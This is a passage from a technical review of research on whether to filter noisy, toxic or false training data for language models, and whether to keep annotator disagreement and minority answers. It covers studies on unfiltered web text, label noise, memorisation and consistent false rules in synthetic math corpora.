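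They did so only when the *temperature*, which sets how randomly a model samples, was close to 0, so that the model nearly always picked the most probable move. At a temperature of 1, it samples moves in proportion to their probabilities. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that in their idealised setting a model at temperature 1 cannot beat the best player in its data, because it has learned the average of the players' choices and so its expected result is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature turns this average into a majority vote, which the good move wins if players blunder in different ways.

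In the games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, which is what we would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that its data was not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who does so. The recorded moves did vary less in this dataset, but three datasets are weak evidence for the explanation. The researchers also caution that this kind of vote removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

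Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea with facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors on the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% when its answers were sampled at temperature 1.

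Real people often share misconceptions, and then the vote fails. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still learn the truth if people write more about subjects they know than about subjects they don't. In their simulations, a model trained on enough such experts became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. This is a reason to keep a wide range of sources in a corpus, but doing so helps only on subjects where informed people write more than misinformed ones.

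### Training on the unfiltered web

The most direct case against filtering is *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026). The title refers to Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* and suggests that a simpler approach that makes better use of computing power will eventually outperform hand-designed filters. Most language models learn from heavily filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One well-known version, DCLM-Baseline, keeps about 1% of it.

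Mohri and colleagues asked how good a model trained on a given body of text can get with unlimited compute. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered copies of it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share left | Approximate tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop words | pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 340 million |
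| Repetition | pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 300 million |
| English | pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 190 million |
| RefinedWeb | pages that pass all of the above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that are not duplicates and that a classifier rates as high quality | 2.1% | 14 million |

They then trained models with 15 million, 80 million, 330 million and 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text many times where necessary. With little computation, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. But after enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached this point sooner. The smallest model showed no sign of ever doing better when trained on unfiltered text than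 on four of the five filtered versions.

The unfiltered sample still did better when Mohri and colleagues increased DCLM-Baseline to 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb copy had. They ran this test because 14 million tokens might have been too few for any model to learn from.

They mainly measured prediction loss, averaged over three other collections: filtered web pages, educational pages and synthetic text. Unfiltered training therefore made the models better at predicting fairly clean text. They also ran three easy question-answering benchmarks, where the results were much noisier but showed roughly the same trend. Neither kind of test shows whether a model has learned specific falsehoods. The experiments on vaccine misinformation and false capitals found that this can happen with little effect on a model's general scores.

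### Adding junk on purpose

To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered sample. The first consisted of strings of meaningless words, drawn from a list of 10,000 random letter sequences. The second consisted of extra web pages with their words in random order.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the 15-million-parameter model, however long it trained. The damage from random strings shrank as models grew. Shuffled pages helped the 330-million-parameter model, which reached a lower loss than it did on the original sample, even when there were several times as many shuffled pages as normal ones. But with the largest amount, eight times the original sample, the model had not yet caught up when training stopped.

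The benefit is plausible because the shuffled pages were new pages. A page about France still mentions Paris when its words are out of order, so a model can learn that the two are related. The model did slightly worse at the start of each document, where there is not yet enough text to determine whether the words are shuffled.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation of why model size matters. Suppose the training data mixes several kinds of text, and each kind can be identified from the input. A model with enough capacity can handle each kind separately, so the junk does not interfere with the rest, while a model with too little capacity has to compromise between them. Random strings and shuffled pages fit the assumption well because they are easy to recognise.

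### False text that looks like good text

A well-written false statement does not fit the assumption. The words "The capital of France is" look the same whether the next word is true or false, so extra capacity does not help a model distinguish the two cases. Mohri and colleagues explicitly make an exception for such text, and they expect a model to learn the wrong capital if its training data often includes "The capital of France is Copenhagen".

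They also worked out when a filter would help. Suppose a share $P$ of the relevant training text gives the right answer, and let $\rho$ be the fraction of wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right text that it keeps. If the model reproduces the frequencies in its data, filtering changes its probability of the right answer from $P$ to

$$\frac{P}{P + (1-P)\rho}$$

A filter that keeps wrong text half as often as right text has $\rho = 0.5$. If 90% of the text is already right, this filter raises the probability of the right answer only to about 95%. If 40% is right, it raises the probability to 57%, which changes the model's top answer from wrong to right. But a filter that looks only at writing quality may keep fluent text equally often whether it is right or wrong. Then $\rho$ is about 1 and the filter doesn't help. If a filter removes a larger share of the right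 text than of the wrong text, it makes the model worse.

The case for leaving the web unfiltered depends on true statements being much more common than false ones. Mohri and colleagues checked this briefly. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and asked GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, whether each page supported the correct answer. Most pages neither supported nor contradicted it. In medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0.

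This is reassuring about textbook facts, but less so about popular misconceptions and breaking news. The Facebook posts about arson arrests in Australia, for example, repeated one false claim in ordinary language. Read cautiously, the study shows that large models can absorb irrelevant and badly written text, which is most of what the usual filters remove.

### Whether filtering still pays today

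Even for junk, the crossover may take a lot of training to reach. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. As the sample grew, models needed more passes over it before the unfiltered text gave better results. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten over the largest.

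Mohri and colleagues then extrapolated to a full Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, assuming either four passes over the data or 600 training tokens per parameter. The crossover came out near $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations under both assumptions. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far, about $5 \times 10^{26}$, and they cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model would need about 170 trillion parameters to use $10^{30}$ operations in four passes over 240 trillion tokens. The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in text, so the exact figure deserves little confidence.

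Developers with smaller budgets still have good reason to filter. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), researchers trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 172 billion tokens chosen from three web datasets, either at random or with a filter. The filtered text gave significantly better results on eight common tasks. Filtering did not reduce the amount of training text, because both models trained on the same number of tokens. The same is usually true for developers who cannot afford to train on everything available.

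*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that when text is scarce, a single pass over unfiltered text beat repeated passes over strictly filtered text, but that moderate filtering was probably better than either. The experiments included mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Mohri and colleagues did not test such models.

The choice of filter matters too. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) examined web pages that a standard quality ranking places below the top tier. A more precise filter kept about 10% of the middle-ranked pages, and models trained on those pages were better than models trained on the whole top tier at every amount of computation tested. The same filter found valuable text among lower-ranked pages that developers often throw away. So crude filters waste good data, as Mohri and colleagues argue, but at these scales training on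 precisely filtered pages worked better than training on the whole top tier.

### Toxic text and easier removal

Some researchers go further and argue that bad text can make a model easier to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, which made up from 0% to 25% of the training data.

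Li and colleagues argue that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share directions in its internal space. In a toy model, they found that a concept overlaps more with others if it is rare in the training data. If toxicity is rare in the data, trying to suppress it in the model may therefore damage unrelated abilities.

They tested this by training simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of each model's attention heads (small components that combine information from different tokens). On average, these classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan data than for the clean one, but the 4chan model also had more heads that were especially good at separating toxic from harmless text.

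Li and colleagues then used steering, which shifts the activity of the most informative heads away from toxicity while the model writes. An automated tool rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary text, and a higher loss means more damage to general ability.

| Training data | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
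| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan data made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the same model was less toxic than the clean one at almost the same loss. The advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. At a loss of about 2.85, the model trained with 4chan data did much better than the clean one on Toxigen but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts. The lowest toxicity scores came with a large increase in loss.

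The benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data and then declined. It also appeared with DPO, a common method of training on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO lowered the Toxigen score to 27.5 for the model with 10% 4chan data and to 38.9 for the clean one. With ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was less than two points. The models were small, and Li and colleagues trained only two of each kind, so the best share of toxic text for a large model could be quite different.

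False facts probably would not work the same way. Toxicity is usually visible in the wording, so a model can learn a general representation of it, which developers can then suppress everywhere at once. A sentence that names the wrong capital of a country looks just like one that names the right capital. To recognise the error, the model must already know the right answer, and false training text undermines that knowledge. Suppressing an insult also leaves a usable reply, whereas a false fact has to be replaced with the correct one. The developers of steering first used it to make answers more truthful, so models may have some internal signal for truth, but it can hardly correct an error that the model has learned as a fact. Li and colleagues study only toxicity and leave other features to future work.

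### Where tolerance breaks down

Even random errors affect some models more than others. Peng and Jin trained several kinds of model on clean data and on data in which half of the labels or target tokens were random errors. They trained the models on noisy data twice as much, so that these saw as many correct examples as the models trained on clean data.

| Model and task | Measure | Clean data | 50% errors |
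| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, predicting text | loss (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.59 |
| Image generator, CIFAR-10 | pictures that match the requested class | 94.1% | 40.6% |
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 95.3% | 85.4% |
| Classifier, 100 ImageNet classes | accuracy | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| Classifier, all 1,000 ImageNet classes | accuracy | 73.8% | 74.8% |

The classifiers' results support the view that more data makes errors less harmful. The accuracy of the one trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet pictures rose slightly, probably because of the extra training. When Peng and Jin kept the amount of training fixed, its accuracy fell by less than three points.

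They describe GPT-2 as robust and the image generator as fragile, and they attribute the difference to how much information each model gets. A text model predicts each word from many earlier ones, while the generator gets only a class name. But much of the contrast may come from the way they scored the models. A generator that reproduced the frequencies in its data would draw the wrong class about half the time, which would cut its score from 94% to 47%, not far above the 40.6% they measured. GPT-2 also seems to have reproduced the frequencies in its data. If a model learns to give half its probability to random tokens, its loss should rise by $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and GPT-2's loss rose by 0.72. Such a model, sampled at temperature 1, would produce a random token about half the time. The classifiers looked better partly because only their top answer counted.

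Peng and Jin also found that GPT-2 did not train properly at the highest noise levels until they increased the batch size, twelvefold at 50% noise. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, studied this kind of failure in models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They inserted random tokens into clean text and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as failed if its loss rose sharply and stayed high, and none of the runs on clean text failed.

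Noise drawn from a small set of tokens caused the most failures, and it made little difference whether those tokens were common or rare. Real web pages contain such noise, including long identification codes made up of a few letters and digits. Larger models failed more often than smaller ones, mostly because they had more layers. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs when only 5% of the tokens were noise. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models absorb junk better once they have trained for long enough, but greater depth can also make training more likely to collapse.

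Zhang, Garg and colleagues found a simple remedy in QK-layernorm, an existing technique that rescales the quantities a model uses to decide which earlier tokens are relevant. It prevented every failure in their 540-million-parameter model, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had failed without it. They still recommend cleaning the data where possible, because among the runs that did not fail, those trained on clean text reached the lowest loss.

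## The view that disagreement should be kept on purpose

Some researchers want to keep labels, documents and model answers that contradict the majority, because they think some of them carry information that the majority answer lacks. Researchers who clean data and those who leave it mostly alone tend to treat such examples as likely errors, and differ over whether removing them is worthwhile. Those who want to keep disagreement make three proposals, which people often confuse.

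| What to keep | Usual alternative | Problem that keeping it should prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every annotator's vote | Store only the majority label | The model is certain about questions that divide people |
| Documents that contradict the prevailing account | Filter them out as unreliable | Rare truths disappear, and nobody can detect a consensus error (a wrong answer that most sources share) |
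| Minority answers when a model trains on its own output | Train on the model's most common answer | The model narrows to a few answers and reinforces its own mistakes |

A developer could accept one proposal and reject the others, for example by keeping every vote on whether a comment is offensive while deleting every page that denies the moon landings. Evidence for one proposal is therefore not evidence for the others, and most of the research is about votes.

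### Disagreement as observer error

The classic method for combining conflicting votes comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records in which observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates each observer's error rates by alternating between two steps. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and calculates how often each observer departs from them. Then it uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving reliable observers more weight. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

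Suppose one observer is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common. The accurate observer records "yes" and the other two record "no". If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of "yes" are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$$

so the method gives "yes" a probability of 80%, although the majority voted "no".

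This improves on a simple majority when observers differ in skill. But the model assumes that every question has one true answer, so it treats any split vote as the result of observers' mistakes, even when the question has two reasonable answers.

### Disagreement as information about the question

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, rejected that assumption for tasks that involve interpreting language. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. Workers all agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus, but disagreed about one that describes the use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. A reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't quite state it. The disagreement shows that this sentence is a poor example for teaching a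 model what "treats" looks like.

Their system turns the votes into a score. If $v_r$ workers choose relation $r$, the score for that relation is

$$\frac{v_r}{\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

If a sentence gets eight votes for "treats" and six for "prevents", the scores are 0.8 and 0.6. The highest score measures how clear the sentence is, and unclear sentences count for less in training and testing.

Aroyo and Welty also argue that stricter instructions can produce agreement without improving the labels. One set of official guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the nation's capital counts as evidence that she is located there. Expertise can also mislead annotators, as when medical experts marked a causal relation between haemophilia and a joint disease in a sentence that did not state one, because they knew it to be true.

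They also claim that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and closely tied to consensus. This claim is much stronger than their evidence supports, and it would undermine the case for keeping dissenting documents, because a popular misconception could not be wrong if agreement made it true. Their method for recording votes works just as well without this claim.

### Splits that recur with new annotators

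A split vote might still be ordinary noise. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this by checking whether the same split reappeared in ratings the analysis had not used. They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fifty people rated each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

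They set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, the shape we would expect if everyone were estimating the same answer with random error. The other could use several bell curves if the ratings seemed to form separate groups. If the groups were an accident of the sample, the second model should predict the ten ratings set aside no better than the first.

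One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them the model had a second group with more than a fifth of the weight. Models with extra groups generally predicted the unseen ratings better. The answer for one such pair depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested the objection that raters disagree because they lack context. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for word pairs to 0.41 for sentences containing those words, and to 0.56 for sentences with a full paragraph of context. The advantage of the model with several groups also rose between words and sentences, then stayed about level. They call this part exploratory because long passages take raters more effort. But fatigue should scatter the ratings, and would not by itself produce a second group.

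A recurring split rules out careless clicking, but it doesn't prove that both groups are right. If a quarter of raters misread the instructions in the same way, that would also produce a split that recurs in new ratings. Harvey and colleagues raised the same objection to agreement scores.

The study also found that a model's confidence is a poor substitute for the lost votes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model of the time, on the datasets' usual single labels. They then looked only at pairs where the model's top answer matched the majority, and its probabilities were still far from how the raters had split. Its confidence was high on some pairs that divided the raters and low on others where they agreed.

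### Human label variation

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave this kind of disagreement its current name, *human label variation*. The term means plausible differences between annotators who are doing their best, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. For example, if someone asks "Everything ok?" and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent", annotators could reasonably label the reply as a yes or a no. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold.

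Plank sorts existing methods into those that resolve variation in labels and those that embrace it. Dawid and Skene's method, majority voting and the deletion of items with low agreement all resolve variation. Methods that embrace it train on each annotator's labels, either alone or together with the majority label. Plank urges developers to publish each annotator's labels, even if only for part of a dataset, because nobody can recover them from the majority label.

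In one example, 100 annotators compared two sentences, the first saying that technological advances generally come in waves and the second that advances in electronics do. Of the 100, 82 judged that the second sentence follows from the first, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. The majority label records only the answer that 82 of them gave, while a soft label would record all three answers, as 82%, 17% and 1%.

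*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* by Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) makes the strongest current case for keeping annotators' votes. It concerns preference data, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to earlier research it cites, annotators disagree on more than 30% of the items in two such datasets, and pure error explains fewer than a quarter of these cases. In one example from the paper, annotators chose between a flat "no" and a more open answer when a language model was asked whether it would need a body to be sentient.

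Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve disagreement among annotators as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), whether or not it improves performance. If a model will serve people with different values, its training data should not present one group's preferences as everyone's. This argument does not depend on whether soft labels improve robustness, which is a separate question for experiments. But data from a narrow pool of annotators captures only that pool's disagreements, so Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators much as surveys recruit respondents, with quotas for different groups.

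### Rare truths that look like mistakes

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a mathematical basis for keeping unusual labels and documents. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species in many settings. A few of these types are very common and many are rare, which gives the data a *long tail*. In a dataset of $n$ examples, many rare types appear exactly once. Some of them have a frequency of around one in $n$ and will probably appear again, while others are much rarer and hardly ever recur. A single example is not enough to determine which kind it is, and it may not be enough to determine whether an unexpected label is a mistake or a real exception.

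Suppose a classifier learns from 10,000 photographs whether mushrooms are edible. Two hundred species appear in one photograph each, look like edible species, and are labelled "poisonous". The label is right for 150 of them and wrong for the other 50. A cleaning method that removes examples that don't fit the general pattern will delete all 200. The model then classifies all 200 species as edible and is wrong about 150. If it is trained without the cleaning and memorises the labels, it is wrong about 50.

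If each species makes up one in 10,000 of the mushrooms that people later photograph, deleting the labels raises errors on these species from 0.5% to 1.5% of all photographs. The model also goes from wrongly rejecting 50 edible species to recommending 150 poisonous ones.

The result reverses if 150 of the labels are mistakes and only 50 are right. With two possible answers, memorising a one-off label helps when the label is more likely right than wrong. But if 290 photographs of a common species are labelled "edible" and ten "poisonous", a model can learn the answer from the 290, and deleting the ten does no harm. Feldman makes the same distinction and notes that memorising wrong labels in a well-covered group is unnecessary and can hurt.

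Feldman's theorem gives the cost of ignoring a correct one-off example as

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbf{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbf{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a type and the averages run over all types. This is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works it out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 types, with the second most common type half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their type, and ignoring each costs about $0.47/n$ in accuracy. A learner that guessed among ten equally common classes instead would be wrong nine times in ten, so its error rate would rise by about $0.17 \times 0.9 \times 0.47$, or 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error rate in this setting is about 15%.

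When labels can be wrong, the accuracy lost by ignoring them is multiplied by the margin by which the recorded label is more likely to be right than any other. In the mushroom example the margin is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, so ignoring 200 labels lowers accuracy by $200 \times 0.5 / 10{,}000$, the one percentage point found above.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real networks. They counted a label as memorised if a network tended to predict it when the example was in the training data but not when it was absent. Some of the memorised pictures in standard datasets were mislabelled or outliers, while others were correctly labelled but unusual. Removing the memorised pictures from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many cases in which a network's success on a test picture depended on one similar, unusual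 training picture.

So a filter that removes the examples a model predicts poorly will remove some useful ones. Many of the ImageNet pictures that confident learning flagged had no error, though nobody established how many of these were rare types. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorisation can reduce performance when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical datasets.

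For text, Feldman's reasoning supports keeping an odd page about an obscure subject, because it may be the only source. It doesn't support keeping a page that contradicts thousands of others on a well-covered subject, because a model can infer the answer from the others. The argument for keeping such a page comes from the philosophy of science.

### Rival accounts and shared blind spots

Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, starts from the premise that data alone are never enough to establish which theory is right. For instance, scientists need background assumptions to treat a correlation as evidence of a cause. If everyone in a field shares an assumption, nobody is likely to question it, but critics with a different point of view are more likely to notice it.

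The Austrian philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend drew the more radical conclusion that scientists should build and defend as many alternative theories as possible, to maximise the chance of refuting existing ones. He held this view in the 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*. His best-known example is Brownian motion, the constant jitter of tiny particles in a liquid. It conflicts with the strict form of the second law of thermodynamics, but Feyerabend argued that physicists could not have shown this by testing the law alone. They needed a rival theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules, to understand what the jitter meant and to know what to measure.

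Applied to a training corpus, the argument is that a filter based on current consensus removes the documents that could show where the consensus is wrong. When the consensus is wrong, most of the text the filter removes is correct, and removing it makes the model worse. The developer gets no warning, because the benchmark answers probably come from the same consensus.

But the analogy between a scientific community and a training corpus is loose. Besides dissent, Longino requires a community to have public forums for criticism and to change its beliefs in response to good objections. Pretraining provides neither, since it mostly teaches a model how often people make each claim. Keeping a dissenting document makes an objection available to the model, but experiments are needed to show whether the model can use it to correct a false majority view.

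### Minority answers in a model's own output

Models increasingly learn from model-written text, which is less varied than human writing. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. Asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on a reference list, and they named Einstein most often. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) cite several earlier studies in which training on human preferences narrowed a model's answers or pushed them towards majority views.

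Training a model on its own answers can narrow their range further. Suppose a model gives a common wrong answer to a problem 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and another wrong answer 20% of the time. The developer has no answer key, so the model trains only on answers that two independent samples agree on. The chance that two samples agree on an answer is the square of its probability. If the model learns to reproduce the surviving answers, the common wrong answer rises to 65.8%, while the right answer falls to 23.7% and the other wrong answer to 10.5%.

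| Round of training | Common wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 2 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

After three rounds, the model has almost no right answers left to learn from. Keeping some minority answers would slow that loss. But if 50% of the answers had been right at the start, the same procedure would have raised that share to 98%, and keeping minority answers would have preserved mistakes. The proposal therefore helps only on problems where the most common answer is wrong, and the developer usually doesn't know which those are. The studies of narrow output show that variety disappears, which is at best indirect evidence that keeping minority answers would make a model more accurate.

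### False balance

The main objection to all three proposals is that most dissent may be wrong. Keeping it could then create false balance, the impression that two positions have similar support when the evidence strongly favours one.

Keeping dissent is different from amplifying it. If 1% of the relevant pages make a false claim, pretraining should give it a probability of only about 1%. A developer creates false balance by repeating those pages until they match the others in number, or by training the model to present every question as having two equal sides. Natural proportions don't guarantee fairness either, because they reflect how much people write rather than how good their evidence is. A small group that publishes a lot can make a weak position look well supported.

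Votes have a similar problem. If one of 20 labels for a clear photograph of a bird is a misclick, the votes show 5% doubt even though none of the annotators was unsure.

Supporters of keeping disagreement do not want to keep mistakes, and they have several ways to separate them from valid variation. One is to look at the type of question. Plank accepts a single answer for questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", where informed people agree.

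Another approach is to look at each annotator's record. Aroyo and Welty treat workers as unreliable if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences so that workers aren't penalized for being assigned them. In their experiments, this method identified low-quality workers with over 90% effectiveness. But it would also reject a lone expert who is right, and it could accept a group of workers who share a misunderstanding.

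Asking annotators for reasons is a more direct way to tell errors from real disagreement. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, describe a project in which annotators explain their labels and a second round of judgments checks whether each label and explanation is valid. This check should remove accidental clicks but can keep an unusual label if there is a good reason for it. The method is expensive, and Xu and colleagues note that explanations help but don't fully separate errors from real variation.

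Disagreement among documents or model answers is usually tested against an outside standard. Kirsten and colleagues count only valid answers as diversity, so a hallucinated proof doesn't count. Longino likewise holds that shared public standards limit which criticisms a community has to address. People from every relevant viewpoint should be able to take part, but need not have equal authority on every subject. On this view, a critic of a vaccine study deserves a hearing for pointing out a flaw in the data, but not merely for disagreeing.

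These standards work best where people already know how to check an answer. On contested questions, the choice of standard can be part of the dispute. Nie and colleagues list the selection of "valid" perspectives among the field's open difficulties. Gruber and colleagues point out a related circularity in research on votes, where researchers infer from disagreement that a task is subjective, then cite its subjectivity as the reason the disagreement is legitimate.

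For cases that need a single decision, Xu and colleagues suggest a compromise based on the courts. When judges disagree, the majority's ruling is binding, but the court also publishes the dissenting opinions, which later judges can consult. A dataset could similarly store the best-supported answer together with the dissenting answers and the reasons for them. Someone would still have to decide which answer has the best support. If they got it wrong, later developers could use the record to correct the mistake.

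## Does it matter whether the errors agree with one another?

In the ten-class example, the probability of "horse" was 40% whether or not the errors were scattered. Scattering helped only because it divided the other 60% among several wrong answers. Training on contradictory answers might also move probability towards the truth, so that a right answer found in half of the documents gets more than half of the probability. If it does, scattered errors are even less harmful than the example suggests.

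Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training language models from scratch on a corpus of maths problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. The experiment drew on the link between prediction and compression, since text that follows a simple rule takes less space to store. A model has to memorise random errors one by one, but it needs to learn a false rule only once. Krestnikov therefore expected the truth to have an advantage over random errors but not over a consistent false rule.

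### One problem, two solutions

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. For example, one problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution ends with 2x + 15, while a wrong one has an error in the last step and ends with 2x + 11. In one version of the corpus, the mistakes are random. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all follow the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Right and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike, so a model can't use frequency or style to tell which are right.

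Researchers usually test such a model by checking whether it gives the right answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. When errors are scattered, this test makes the model look better than it is. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, the average in this corpus, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. The model passes every comparison, even though it has only reproduced the frequencies in its data.

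Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

When half the answers in the training data are correct, a model that reproduces the frequencies in its data scores 50%, however many different wrong answers make up the other half. A higher score means that the model gives the correct answer more often than it appears in the data.

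| Parameters | Scattered errors, all possible wrong answers counted | Scattered errors, only the one in the corpus counted | One consistent false rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

When the errors were scattered, the largest of these models gave the right answer 59% of the probability, nine points more than its share of the data. Counting only the error in the corpus makes this gain look three times as large. In the usual comparison, the right answer came out ahead 87.4% of the time.

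Small models assign some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low scores don't mean that they favoured the errors in the data. On a similar corpus with no errors, where the ideal score is 100%, a 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64.1% and an 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%.

The right answer had no advantage over the consistent rule at any size. Its scores fell slightly below 50%, largely because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter text tends to be more probable. On problems whose two solutions were the same length, the scores were 46.7–49.3%.

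A second corpus with a different error generator gave almost the same results at 86 million parameters, 59.4% against scattered errors and 50.1% against consistent ones. In that corpus, the advantage over scattered errors already appeared at 12 million parameters. Krestnikov also tested consistent errors in ordinary prose by changing each name in Wikipedia paragraphs to the same replacement each time, so that every "France" became "Japan", for example. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text gave the original version of a new paragraph the higher probability in only 46–49% of cases.

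### When the model can predict the wrong answer

Real errors often fall between random slips and a single false rule. A group of websites might get several facts wrong in different ways, but in a pattern that a model could learn. Krestnikov imitated this by adding one of ten fixed amounts to the correct product, chosen by the last digit of one number in the problem. For example, if the rule adds 6 when that number ends in 3, 23 × 4 gives 98 instead of 92. In the control version, the wrong answer was drawn at random. These models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters and a more modern design, and the test used problems not in the training data.

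| How the corpus chooses the wrong answer | Right answer's share |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers in the problem, a pattern no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| From the last digits of two or three numbers | 47.6–49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
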